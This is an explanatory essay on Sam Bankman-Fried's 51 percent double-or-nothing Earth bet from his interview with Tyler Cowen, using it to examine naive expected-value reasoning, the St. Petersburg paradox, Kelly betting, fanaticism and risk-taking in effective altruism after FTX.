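# Sam Bankman-Fried's 51 percent bet on doubling the world, and naive expected value

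## What Bankman-Fried said, and the arithmetic of the bet

On 6 January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, for the podcast *Conversations with Tyler*. Cowen proposed a game with a 51 percent chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49 percent chance that everything disappears. A winner can play again, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried did not refuse. FTX collapsed in fraud that November, and his answer has become the standard example of expected-value reasoning that goes too far.

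At the time of the interview, Bankman-Fried was widely admired. Besides FTX, he had founded Alameda Research, a trading firm later revealed to have spent FTX customers' money. He was also a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do as much good as possible with money and careers, and he said he was making a fortune in order to give most of it away. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity within the movement, called him "more than just a megadonor". Conversations with Tyler (2022) released Cowen's episode on 9 March, and Cowen announced it on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *My Conversation with the excellent Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022). Bankman-Fried is now serving a 25-year sentence for fraud. Li (2026) reported in *Convicted FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried insists he's innocent in exclusive prison interview* that he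 would welcome a presidential pardon but says he has not lobbied for one.

The *expected value* of a gamble is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the Earth, with its whole future, counts as 1, then one round of Cowen's game has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02, compared with 1 for not playing. A *risk-neutral* person ranks gambles by expected value alone, however much the outcomes differ, and so would play. That person would also be indifferent between one Earth for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of a million Earths, since both have an expected value of 1.

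Benthamite utilitarianism, named after the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total happiness, counting everybody's happiness equally. Ranking outcomes this way does not determine which gambles to take. Somebody could think two happy Earths exactly twice as good as one and still refuse to risk the first on a coin flip to get the second. A utilitarian need not also be risk-neutral, and Cowen asked about risk neutrality separately.

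### The exchange

In the official transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), Cowen led up to the bet in stages. He asked whether Bankman-Fried was "a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian", and Bankman-Fried said yes. Cowen then asked why, if new people are cheap to produce, anyone should spend heavily on extending existing lives. Bankman-Fried agreed, and said life-extension research did not much attract him for that reason. When Cowen asked why birth subsidies shouldn't then be the priority, Bankman-Fried was less sure, and had not thought about it hard enough to have a firm view. He said some births might replace others, and accepted Cowen's point that the best-governed countries tend to be small. So he was not assuming that more people on one planet meant proportionally more good, which matters for what he said a few minutes later.

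Cowen then asked whether a Benthamite should be "risk-neutral with regard to social welfare". Bankman-Fried answered, "Yes, that I feel very strongly about." Someone can hold this view about welfare and still be quite cautious about money. A second million dollars usually buys its owner less happiness than the first, so a person who is risk-neutral about happiness will turn down many fair bets in dollars.

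Then came the game, with two questions packed into it: would he play, and would he keep on playing, double or nothing?

Bankman-Fried had one caveat, and apologized for being a "party pooper" in raising it. He was assuming that the two Earths sat in noninteracting universes. If they shared a universe, the people of the first Earth might have colonized the second planet eventually anyway, and then the copy would add less than a whole Earth's worth of value. The margin in Cowen's bet is so thin that this caveat could decide whether to take it. Suppose the first Earth is worth 1 and the second adds *v*. The bet is then worth 0.51 × (1 + *v*), which exceeds 1 only if *v* is above about 0.96. If future colonists would have captured even a twentieth of the second Earth's value without any bet, a risk-neutral utilitarian should decline.

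Bankman-Fried's caveat was about whether the stakes are *linear in value*, meaning that two equally good worlds are exactly twice as good as one. He thought this held for separate universes but might fail if both worlds were in the same universe. Cowen told him to hold all that constant and assume he really would be getting two Earths, at a 49 percent risk of losing everything.

Bankman-Fried then raised a second doubt, and dropped it almost in the same breath. "How do you really know that's what's happening?" he asked, added "Blah, blah, blah, whatever", and agreed to "take the pure hypothetical". Within a thought experiment that is a fair move, since Cowen was free to stipulate the odds. Anywhere else the doubt would be decisive. The break-even probability is exactly 50 percent. A player who believes the chance of winning is 51 percent when it is really 49 has a bet worth 0.98 per round,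 and after ten rounds the expected value is about 0.82 of an Earth where the player's own figures gave 1.22. An error of two percentage points is enough to turn the best available choice into the wrong one. (Nobody estimates the odds of planetary events to within two percentage points.)

He knew about this kind of problem. Earlier in the interview, he had said that the core of what made him good at trading was putting numbers on a messy world while aware of "forgetting an enormous number of factors". He had also said that a utilitarian turns things into numbers in the end and picks the biggest, without ever being sure of the calculation. He did not discuss, in those remarks or in the exchange about the Earth, how large the uncertainty has to be before picking the biggest number stops being a good rule.

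Cowen asked what the chance was that anything would be left if Bankman-Fried kept playing. "Don't I just St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence?" he said. The St. Petersburg paradox concerns a coin game with infinite expected winnings that hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bankman-Fried replied, "Well, not necessarily. Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

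The reply correctly describes what could happen over any fixed number of rounds, but Bankman-Fried named an outcome when Cowen had asked for a probability. Calling that outcome "the other option" makes the two results sound similarly likely, which is true for one flip but not for ten.

Cowen then asked Bankman-Fried whether Benthamite utilitarianism had any implication that he thought could not be right. Bankman-Fried declined to name one and offered what he called something weaker, an area where he did not know the right framework. "All this math works really nicely as long as all the numbers are finite," he said. Once infinite happiness is a possibility, one has to compare different sizes of infinity, and addition no longer works in the usual way. He knew of nobody who had thought about the subject and come away satisfied. Cowen recalled the philosopher Derek Parfit telling him much the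 same. Bankman-Fried called infinities "a relevant unknown" and would not use the difficulty as a reason to set them aside.

He did not connect this to the game he had just discussed, but the two are related. With a fixed number of rounds, all the numbers are finite and his arithmetic is correct. If play never ends, the expected value grows without bound, and he said he no longer trusted the framework in that kind of case.

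### What he accepted

In the transcript, Bankman-Fried accepted the hypothetical and defended repeated play on its merits, but he did not say outright that he would keep flipping the coin until the world was gone, as the popular version has it. The closest he came to a flat yes was "With one caveat," and he never said how many rounds he would play. Cowen said "Then you keep on playing the game," and Bankman-Fried did not dispute it.

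Shorter versions lose more. When Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him in March 2024, the news outlet Inner City Press quoted the judge as describing a man "willing to flip a coin" over the continued existence of life on earth. Cowen set that line beside his own transcript in Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. The second Earth has dropped out of the judge's sentence, and without it the bet has no point at all. (Kaplan may have had a different remark in mind, since Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified at the trial about a similar coin flip.)

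In November 2026 Eli Goldfine, a 14-year-old podcaster, asked Bankman-Fried in a prison interview whether he would flip a 51/49 coin for his own freedom. *Sam Bankman-Fried Says AI Has 25% Chance of Ending Humanity* (Dellinger, 2026) reproduced the question from Goldfine's own list of topics. The question is about personal risk, whereas the view he felt "very strongly" about in 2022 concerned social welfare, and a person can be risk-neutral about social welfare while being risk-averse about their own life.

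In his 2022 answer to Cowen, Bankman-Fried committed himself to maximizing value in expectation. Discussions of the bet tend to confuse this belief with two others, that the good one does is proportional to the money one has and that one's own rough estimates deserve trust. People can hold any of these beliefs without the others.

Money is not at stake in the game. Elsewhere in the interview, Cowen asked whether effective altruism was still short of funds. Bankman-Fried said that people exaggerated how far the shortage had ended, and that he could see "billions a year" going to very effective uses. That implies that returns fall off slowly over some range, which is a much weaker claim than that value is *linear in money*, meaning that twice the money does twice the good.

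Bankman-Fried didn't have to trust an estimate, because Cowen supplied the odds. *Naive expected value* means acting on a rough explicit estimate while leaving out its likely errors, harm to others and the damage done by breaking rules. Accepting a bet with stipulated odds is not an example of it. The calculation even includes the harm to others, since it gives everyone's death a 49 percent chance and a value of zero. It is reasonable to object that nobody on Earth has agreed to the bet, but that is an objection to Benthamite utilitarianism, which gives consent no weight of its own, and it would apply just as much if the odds of winning were 99 percent.

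### Repeated play

To have anything left after *n* rounds, the player must win all *n* of them. If the flips are independent, the probability of that is 0.51^n. The prize doubles each time, so a player who wins every round holds 2^n worlds. Multiplying the two gives an expected value of (0.51 × 2)^n = 1.02^n.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Worlds, if so | Expected value | Median outcome |
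|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 | 2 worlds |
| 2 | 26% | 4 | 1.04 | nothing |
| 3 | 13% | 8 | 1.06 | nothing |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 | nothing |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 | nothing |
| 20 | about 1 in 700,000 | 1,048,576 | 1.49 | nothing |
| 35 | about 1 in 17 billion | about 34 billion | 2.00 | nothing |

The median is the middle outcome. At least half the time the player does that well or better, and at least half the time that well or worse. For a single round the median is two worlds, because the chance of winning is just over one half. After two rounds there is already a 74 percent chance that everything is gone, so the median for any game of two or more rounds is nothing, the result Cowen called "nonexistence."

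The expected value still rises, but slowly. It takes about 35 rounds to reach 2, the value of getting the second Earth for certain. By then the chance that anybody is left is about one in 17 billion. The average comes entirely from that rare outcome, which has a huge number of worlds in it, so almost no run of the game resembles the average.

If a million separate Earths each played ten rounds, about 1,190 would survive, with 1,024 worlds apiece. That makes roughly 1.22 million worlds where there had been one million, a gain of 22 percent. The other 998,810 or so Earths would be gone. Cowen's player has only one Earth. The risk-neutral position is that this makes no difference, and that a single Earth should take the gamble for the same reason the million would. I think most people who recoil from the bet are rejecting that step. The sum is right, but they doubt that a sum over outcomes that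 mostly will never happen should govern a choice that happens once.

The arithmetic also provides no stopping point. A player who holds *W* worlds and faces another round chooses between keeping *W* for certain and taking a gamble with an expected value of 1.02 × *W*. The ratio is the same in every round, so a risk-neutral player's reason for taking the first flip is also a reason for taking the next. A player can justify stopping only by considering something outside the calculation, such as a doubt about the odds or a suspicion that the millionth world adds less value than the second did.

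A player who never stops loses everything with probability 1, because the chance of winning every round shrinks toward zero. The loss comes on average at about the second flip (1 ÷ 0.49 is roughly 2.04). If value means what is left at the end, playing forever has an expected value of zero. Yet among plans with a fixed number of rounds, each extra round raises the expected value, so a risk-neutral player always has a reason to stop one round later. A player who acts on that reason every time ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan.

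## The St. Petersburg and Kelly objections

Cowen's warning to Bankman-Fried about nonexistence invoked a puzzle that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli set out in a letter of 1713. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives the standard version. A player flips a fair coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first flip pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8, and so on, doubling each time. The first possibility adds 1/2 × $2 = $1 to the expected winnings, the second adds 1/4 × $4 = $1, and every later one adds another dollar, so the expected winnings are infinite. Someone who goes by expected winnings should therefore pay any price for a single play, even though three plays in four bring in $4 or less.

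Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published the classic answer in 1738. He proposed that the satisfaction people get from wealth grows with its logarithm, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 is as good as going from $1 million to $2 million. If we ignore the player's other money, the expected logarithm of the winnings is 2 ln 2, or ln 4, so a person with Bernoulli's tastes would value the game at $4.

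The falling value of each extra dollar resolves the original game, but Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that the paradox returns if the prizes grow fast enough to make up for it. The modern game pays 2, 4, 8 and so on units of whatever the player values, instead of money. Cowen's bet has the same form because he stipulated that the second Earth was worth as much as the first, so Bankman-Fried could not answer that the later worlds would matter less to him.

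### How Cowen's game differs

In the St. Petersburg game, the player decides only how much to pay, and the coin determines when the game ends. In Cowen's game, the player decides after every win whether to flip again. Also, the expected value in Cowen's game is finite at every round (1.02^n after *n* rounds), so a risk-neutral player can compare any two stopping points.

Stopping later always has a higher expected value than stopping earlier, so there is no best stopping point. Yet never stopping is worth nothing in expectation, because a player who never stops never collects, whereas any plan with a last round leaves some chance of collecting an enormous prize.

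The two games are closer than they look, though. Suppose the player draws the number of rounds at random before starting, with a probability of 0.02 ÷ 1.02^n of drawing *n*. (This is the same as resolving to quit after each win with a probability of just under 2 percent.) The chance of drawing *n* and then winning all *n* flips is

0.02 × (0.51 ÷ 1.02)^n = 0.02 × (1/2)^n,

and the prize is 2^n worlds. So the plan amounts to a 98 percent chance of nothing and a 2 percent chance of playing the St. Petersburg game for worlds. Its expected value is infinite. Bankman-Fried told Cowen that he distrusted expected-value reasoning once infinities came in, and there was one available inside the game he had just accepted.

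### The ways out and what they cost

The gentlest change is to let extra worlds count for slightly less. Suppose the value of *W* worlds is *W* raised to some power *a*. The expected value of one flip is then 0.51 × 2^a times the value of what the player already has, so the flip is worth taking only if *a* is above about 0.971. With a square root, the multiple is 0.72, and the player declines at every round. Bernoulli's logarithm would make the player far too cautious. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the player would refuse the bet even with a 99.9999 percent chance of doubling.

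Another possibility is that value has a ceiling. There is then a best point to stop, but it can still be a terrible one. Suppose a player values every world equally up to 1,000 and gives no value to any beyond that. After nine wins the player has 512 worlds, and a tenth flip has an expected value of 0.51 × 1,000 = 510, so the player should stop. The chance of winning all nine flips is 0.23 percent. Even with a ceiling, the Earth is almost certainly destroyed, unless the ceiling is so low that the second world already adds noticeably less value than the first.

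A ceiling also has the odd consequence that a player near it would refuse to run a one-in-a-million risk for any number of additional worlds. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call theories like this *timid* and prove that every theory of uncertain prospects is timid, reckless or non-transitive. *Reckless* theories recommend giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormous. Non-transitive theories allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Bankman-Fried's view is reckless in this sense, but any critic's theory must also have at least one of these three problems.

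Or the player could ignore very small probabilities. The French naturalist Buffon argued for this in 1777 and put the threshold at 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, which he thought such a man disregards. The standard objection is that any particular ordering of a shuffled deck has a probability far below that, yet one of them always turns up. The threshold has a worse problem in Cowen's game. It rules out committing in advance to fourteen rounds but allows thirteen, with about 1 chance in 6,300 of survival. It also never applies to a player who decides one flip at a time, because each flip has a 51 percent chance of winning.

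The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory does better. It lets people give less weight to the probability of the better outcomes. One weighting she discusses replaces a probability *p* with *p*², which makes the first flip worth 0.51² × 2 = 0.52 worlds. The player declines, since that is less than the one world they already have, and would accept only for a prize of about 3.85 worlds or more. The theory keeps worlds at their full value and gives a reason to decline the first round as well as the fiftieth. But if Cowen had offered to quadruple the Earth at each flip, the same player would value a round at 0.51² × 4 = 1.04 and keep accepting, as Bankman-Fried did. Buchak accepts that she also has to ignore some tiny probabilities. Her theory also gives up the independence axiom, the principle that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, should not change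 which of them is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that somebody who violates the axiom can lose out in a series of choices designed to exploit this.

### Fanaticism

*Fanaticism*, in decision theory, means preferring a tiny chance of a large enough good to any certain modest good. The view has serious defenders. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, first compares saving one life for certain with a 99.9999 percent chance of saving ten billion. The second seems plainly better. He then repeatedly lowers the probability by the same proportion and raises the number of lives enormously, and each trade again seems good. After enough steps, the probability is arbitrarily small. If each option is better than the one before and "better than" is transitive, the last is better than the first. To avoid this conclusion, one has to hold that at some point no gain, however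 large, can make up for a slight increase in risk. Wilkinson admits that some readers will readily accept this, but argues that opponents of fanaticism face stranger results. For example, their ranking of two options can depend on events in ancient Egypt that neither option affects.

He also thinks people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor evidence. In the studies he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in a million. Some subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of catastrophic loss.

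None of this justifies taking Cowen's bet. Fanaticism requires only that some prize be large enough, and it leaves open whether two Earths are large enough at 51 percent. Someone who uses Buchak's squared weights and puts no ceiling on value is a fanatic and still turns Cowen down. A 49 percent chance of extinction is also too large for people to round down to zero. Wilkinson's argument applies to the long plans, in which nearly all the expected value comes from outcomes that almost never happen. Even there, his reply to people who say "you only live once" is of limited use. He observes that how well the world goes depends on countless separate decisions by different agents, so fanatical choices will eventually succeed, but the first loss in Cowen's game ends everyone's decisions at once.

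A simpler defense of the flip is that people fail to imagine how good the prize is. "Doubling the Earth" has to mean adding as much good as everything that exists and the whole future that would follow from it, which is far more than the extra people or second planet the phrase suggests. This is a fair point about a single flip, but it gets weaker with each round. Someone who can't picture what would double the value of an already very good universe may be right that nothing could. If so, value has a ceiling and the flipping should stop.

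Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in full generality, but does not conclude that everyone should become a fanatic. Tarsney recommends a middle position, in which a person may have no settled preference between a sure good and a tiny chance of a far greater one. This seems the most comfortable position, although it gives little help to someone who has to choose.

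### Kelly's formula

The other objection to Bankman-Fried concerns how much to stake. The *Kelly criterion* is the rule for sizing repeated bets that maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games early, but with errors. The gambler knows which team probably won, can still bet at even odds, and must decide how much to bet.

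Suppose the gambler stakes a fraction *f* of current wealth each time. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, so after *W* wins and *L* losses a starting fortune V₀ has become

V = V₀ × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L.

Over many bets the share of wins approaches the probability of winning, *p*, and the share of losses approaches *q* = 1 − *p*. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of bets gives the growth rate per bet:

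g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + q ln(1 − f).

The slope of this curve is p/(1 + f) − q/(1 − f). It is zero when *f* = *p* − *q*, and that is the Kelly stake. With Cowen's odds it comes to 0.51 − 0.49, or 2 percent of the bankroll. These are the results for a gambler who starts with $1 and makes 1,000 bets at those odds:

| Share staked each time | Growth rate per bet | Median result | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
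| 2% | 0.0002 | $1.22 | $1.49 |
| 4% | about 0 | $1.00 | $2.22 |
| 10% | −0.003 | $0.05 | $7.37 |
| 50% | −0.133 | practically nothing | about $21,000 |
| 100% | minus infinity | nothing | about $400 million |

When the stake exceeds about 4 percent, the growth rate turns negative and the typical gambler gets poorer, even though the bet is favorable. The expected value keeps rising with the stake through the last row of the table. Kelly wrote that staking everything maximizes expected capital, but that this "would be little comfort", since a gambler who went on indefinitely would be broke with probability one.

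A small overestimate of the chance of winning can also eliminate the growth the formula is meant to produce. If the true chance is 50.5 percent, the right stake is 1 percent, and a gambler who thinks the chance is 51 percent and stakes 2 percent gets no growth. This is one reason many professionals bet half the Kelly amount or less.

Kelly's formula is harder to interpret when the stake is the Earth. Kelly listed the ability to vary the stake as an essential requirement, but nobody can put up 2 percent of a planet's existence in Cowen's game. In *Risk and Uncertainty*, the economist Paul Samuelson recalls that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam defined a coward as someone who won't bet even at two-to-one odds with the choice of side. Samuelson corrected him, saying that a coward is someone who won't make a *sufficiently small* bet on those terms. Cowen offered only one size of bet, so the choice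 is between staking nothing (growth of zero) and staking everything (growth of minus infinity). A follower of Kelly would refuse to bet, even with a 99.9999 percent chance of winning. Applied to worlds, the formula therefore adds nothing to Bernoulli's logarithm and has the same fault.

### The 2020 thread

Bankman-Fried had discussed the Kelly criterion in a Twitter thread, "Better is Bigger", more than a year before he talked to Cowen. *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* (Haghani and White, 2022) dates the thread to 10 December 2020. He began with a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time and pays even odds. He correctly said that under Kelly, someone with $100,000 should bet $50,000. At even odds, the fraction to bet is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, which here is 0.75 − 0.25, or one half.

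Bankman-Fried then considered what he called a wackier bet, with a 10 percent chance of winning and a payout of 10,000 times the stake. At odds of *b* to 1, the Kelly fraction is *p* − *q*/*b*, where *p* is the chance of winning and *q* the chance of losing. Here it is 0.1 − 0.9/10,000, or very nearly 10 percent, which comes to about $10,000 of a $100,000 bankroll. Bankman-Fried said he would probably do "more like $50k", because his utility was closer to linear than logarithmic. If it had been strictly linear, he would have staked the full $100,000. He compared his own money with trillions of dollars' worth of problems, a scale at which winning or losing thousands or even millions barely changes the value of an extra dollar. Whether the good done really is linear in money is a separate question.

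This passage has become evidence that he courted ruin, so it is worth working out. With half the bankroll staked, the growth rate is

0.1 × ln(5,001) + 0.9 × ln(0.5) = 0.85 − 0.62 = 0.23.

At Kelly's 10 percent, the growth rate is about 0.60. Bankman-Fried would have given up more than half of that, but his growth rate would still have been positive, and a gambler who repeatedly staked half the bankroll on this bet would almost surely become rich. Growth turns negative only above about 62 percent. Cowen's bet, with everything staked at 51/49, has a growth rate of minus infinity. In the thread, Bankman-Fried favored more risk than Kelly advised, on an extremely favorable bet that he imagined making once. He did not accept certain ruin there; if he ever did, it was later, when Cowen asked whether he would keep playing.

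Haghani and White, who are investment managers, make a stronger case about the principle behind it. They estimate that most affluent people would bet between 0.1 and 1 percent of their wealth on a 1 percent chance of 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly fraction is 0.99 percent, at the top of that range. Someone with no aversion to risk would bet everything. Haghani and White argue that repeatedly buying fairly priced stock market options would be enough to bankrupt such a person, even without a crypto exchange.

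### Does Kelly bind someone who is risk-neutral?

Bankman-Fried presented Kelly betting as the right rule for people with logarithmic utility, and therefore as optional for him. The writer Sarah Constantin thinks he misunderstood it. In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, she points out that the logarithm enters because repeated bets multiply, regardless of how the gambler feels about money. Kelly said this himself, and his result is that a gambler who bets the Kelly fraction will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of someone who bets any other fixed fraction and stay ahead. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* likewise interprets Bernoulli's logarithm as the growth rate of one person's wealth over time.

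Constantin is right up to this point. She then concludes that Kelly betting is optimal for anyone who wants the most money in the long run and doesn't care about vanishingly unlikely outcomes. Her conclusion depends mostly on that last condition, because a risk-neutral person does care about such outcomes, in proportion to the money they would bring.

In explaining why the two approaches differ, she wrongly says that the cases in which all-in betting wins have zero probability but still count in the expected value. One of her readers pointed out that a set of outcomes with zero probability adds nothing to an expected value. After any finite number n of all-in bets at 51/49, the chance of an unbroken run of wins is small but positive, and that run accounts for the entire expected value of 1.02^n. The chance reaches zero only if play never ends, and then the run adds nothing to the expected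 value.

Samuelson had answered the stronger claim half a century earlier. In his 1971 paper *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, he granted that the Kelly gambler is "virtually certain" to end up richer after a long sequence. It does not follow that the Kelly strategy has the higher expected utility for any finite number of bets, however large. Suppose a gambler whose satisfaction grows with the square root of wealth faces Cowen's odds and can choose the stake. The best stake is about 4 percent of wealth, twice Kelly's, whether ten bets remain or ten million. The median fortune at that stake doesn't grow, so the Kelly gambler will almost surely pull ahead. Switching to Kelly's stake would still lower the square-root gambler's expected utility, because the rare excellent runs more than make up for usually finishing behind. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log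 of Wealth Big*, Samuelson concedes that the Kelly gambler will beat him but keeps his own tastes for risk.

William Ziemba, a finance professor and longtime advocate of Kelly betting, calls the objections "theoretically correct" in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (2016), and illustrates one of them with a simulation. He ran a sequence of 700 bets, each with a 14 percent edge, 1,000 times from a starting fortune of $1,000. Kelly bettors finished ahead in 870 runs and had more than $100,000 in 166, but in the worst run they had $18 left. Half-Kelly bettors finished ahead in 954 runs and had $145 left in the worst, but they passed $100,000 in only one.

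The long run can also be very long. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* makes this point about risky ventures in general, and it holds for thin edges too. At 51/49, a Kelly bettor needs about 27,000 bets to be 95 percent sure of being ahead of someone who never bet. Constantin's further claim that Kelly gives the best result at every percentile is false over shorter stretches. At the same odds, a stake of about 9 percent gives the best 99th-percentile result over 1,000 bets, and staking everything gives the highest median for a single bet.

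Samuelson is right in this argument, and Kelly had already partly conceded it. Kelly wrote that if the game stops after a set number of bets, the choice depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune. A risk-neutral player who commits to ten rounds of Cowen's game makes that comparison in a way that most people find appalling, but makes no mathematical error. Constantin's charge that Bankman-Fried was wrong "by his own framework" does hold against a player who keeps flipping with no planned last round, because no plan has a lower expected value.

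## Expected value in effective altruism after FTX

Bankman-Fried had a separate argument for the bets he actually made, which were over money, not over worlds like Cowen's. He gave it in an April 2022 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. He thought that good never loses its value as it accumulates: "more good is more good." Money might lose its value, and he admitted he did not know exactly when. But the world has eight billion people, governments spend tens of trillions of dollars a year, and mitigating a single tropical disease can take $1 billion a year. He guessed that donors could spend at least $100 billion before they risked running out of good things to fund. He concluded that someone who wants to do as much good as possible should be aggressive and try to "hit home runs".

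Wiblin said it "would be madness" for someone acting in their own interest to stake $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing, because losing everything is terrible and a second $10 billion would add little to their life. He thought the same bet was "not so crazy" for an altruist, and Bankman-Fried said he completely agreed.

There is a gap between the claim about good and the claim about money. A donor may still have useful things to fund after spending $100 billion, but it doesn't follow that the last billion does as much good as the first. Wiblin's gamble has no room for any difference between them. Its expected payout is exactly the $10 billion staked, so if the second $10 billion does even slightly less good than the first, the altruist should refuse. (Wiblin himself allowed that it might be only "an even bet".)

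### A sure billion or a chance at fifteen

In its written summary of the episode, 80,000 Hours described a more favorable gamble in its own words rather than Bankman-Fried's. A donor can give away $1 billion for certain or take a 10 percent chance of giving away $15 billion. 80,000 Hours recommended the gamble because its expected value is 0.1 × $15 billion = $1.5 billion. Vipul Naik (2022), in *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism*, quotes the summary as evidence that the movement's ideas encouraged Bankman-Fried's risk-taking.

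The sure billion is better if the true chance of success is below 1 in 15, or about 6.7 percent. A donor's estimate of 10 percent only has to be slightly more than 1.5 times the true chance for the gamble to be the worse choice.

The sure billion is also better if the good done by each extra dollar falls fast enough. The gamble is worth taking only if $15 billion does more than ten times as much good as $1 billion. If the good done by *x* billion dollars is *x* raised to some power *a*, then 0.1 × 15^a must be more than 1, which requires *a* to be above about 0.85.

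Failure may also cost other people something. Let *L* be their loss in billions of dollars if the gamble fails, and suppose that each dollar they lose cancels the good of one dollar donated. The two options are equal when

0.1 × 15 − 0.9 × L = 1,

so a loss of about $0.56 billion is enough to reverse the answer. Small errors also combine. If the chance of success is really 8 percent, a loss of about $0.22 billion will do.

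A donor could count customers' losses and still decide to risk their money, though. Many effective altruists think a dollar given to an excellent charity does far more good than a dollar in the account of somebody in a rich country. If it does ten times as much good, customers could lose $5.6 billion before the gamble stopped looking worthwhile. At twenty times, they could lose about $11 billion, which happens to be the size of the FTX fraud according to McKay (2026) in *Sam Bankman-Fried Wants Out of Prison Right Now, Pretty Please*.

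### Where the argument overreaches

Constantin's criticism of Bankman-Fried's views on Kelly betting was partly mistaken, but her argument about donations is stronger. She accepts for the sake of argument that the world's problems could absorb trillions and still denies that this makes $2 billion twice as good as $1 billion. A few thousand dollars may buy mosquito nets at a constant price per net, but a gift of millions changes the organization that receives it, and the first person it hires probably matters more than the hundredth. She notes that Bankman-Fried's own FTX Future Fund supported many small, new organizations, which suggests that he had not found one project whose benefits would keep growing in proportion to its funding. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom she quotes, imagines the first dollar going to a lobbying group run by superstars and the ten-billionth to an incompetent lobbyist.

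A defender of the gamble can reply that other people donate too, but this argument works better for small donors than for Bankman-Fried. Suppose that good grows with the logarithm of what all donors together spend on a problem. If the others spend more than about $11.5 billion, the 10 percent chance of $15 billion still beats a sure $1 billion, because even a win would little more than double the total. A small donor among many can therefore be close to risk-neutral about money. Wiblin, however, introduced Bankman-Fried as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruist and longtermist projects (longtermists give great weight to the far future), and many of those projects had no comparable donor to turn to if he failed.

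Bankman-Fried's favorite example of a good risk was founding FTX. He had given it a 20 percent chance of success, which made him the most optimistic person at the company. He thought the possible profits justified trying. Constantin calls this a "no-brainer" that doesn't require unusual views about altruism or risk. Almost any founder would accept a one-in-five chance of a business bringing in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

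Bankman-Fried talked about failure as if the worst result were ending up with nothing, as it often is for a startup founder. In a talk to Stanford's effective altruism group, he told students that if they put their chance of reaching a target above 30 percent, they were almost certainly not being ambitious enough, and that they should probably expect the median amount they could donate to be zero or very close to it. Naik objects that the result can be worse than zero. People developed this reasoning for their own savings, and a company that holds other people's money can do much worse than leave its owner with nothing to give. One of Naik's readers added that charities and inventions tend to have rare, huge successes, whereas a financial exchange has a rare, huge collapse, so its owner can see years of good results and learn to take too much risk.

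Expected value calculations can account for this because they can include negative outcomes. Naik accepts much of the basic logic but criticizes how Bankman-Fried used it. He makes a similar point about 80,000 Hours' career advice, which told ambitious readers to limit their downsides but discussed backup plans only for the readers, not for the customers and investors who might depend on them.

Naik also suspects optimism bias: someone who thinks they have a 30 percent chance of success probably has a much smaller one. When Wiblin asked Bankman-Fried how likely he was to end up giving away less than $1 billion, Bankman-Fried said the odds were certainly below 10 percent. He put the chance of giving away more than $50 billion at about even, adding that he was "sort of making it up". FTX filed for bankruptcy about seven months after the episode came out. The bankruptcy alone doesn't show that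 his estimate was wrong, but he had reason to be more pessimistic when he gave it, because Ellison had already warned him that Alameda might be unable to repay its loans.

He had told the Stanford students that a calculation which "seems like it can't possibly be right but kind of feels cool" is probably right in expectation. This is close to recommending naive expected value. A surprising answer is often a sign that one of the inputs is wrong, but he treated it as an opportunity.

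### Rules for people who calculate

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, warned effective altruists about maximization in September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed. He wrote that they try to maximize the good even though they disagree about what it is and cannot reliably define or measure it. People who maximize one thing tend to neglect other things. Karnofsky thought that the movement mostly avoided trouble because its members had good judgment and moderate habits, but that its ideas gave them too little guidance on when to stop maximizing.

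A maximizer can answer that if moderation does more good, maximizers should be moderate. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell develops this into a defense of utilitarianism. He argues that the theory gives a standard for judging outcomes but leaves open how people should make decisions. A naive utilitarian who calculates that a fraud would do more good goes ahead with it, while a prudent utilitarian keeps the rule against fraud even when breaking it seems better, knowing that such calculations are usually wrong because people deceive themselves and underrate the damage to trust.

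This is still expected-value reasoning, applied to a way of making decisions instead of a single act. If only one in twenty frauds that look beneficial to their planners really is, trusting such calculations would do more good than harm only if the gain from that one exceeded nineteen times the average loss from the rest.

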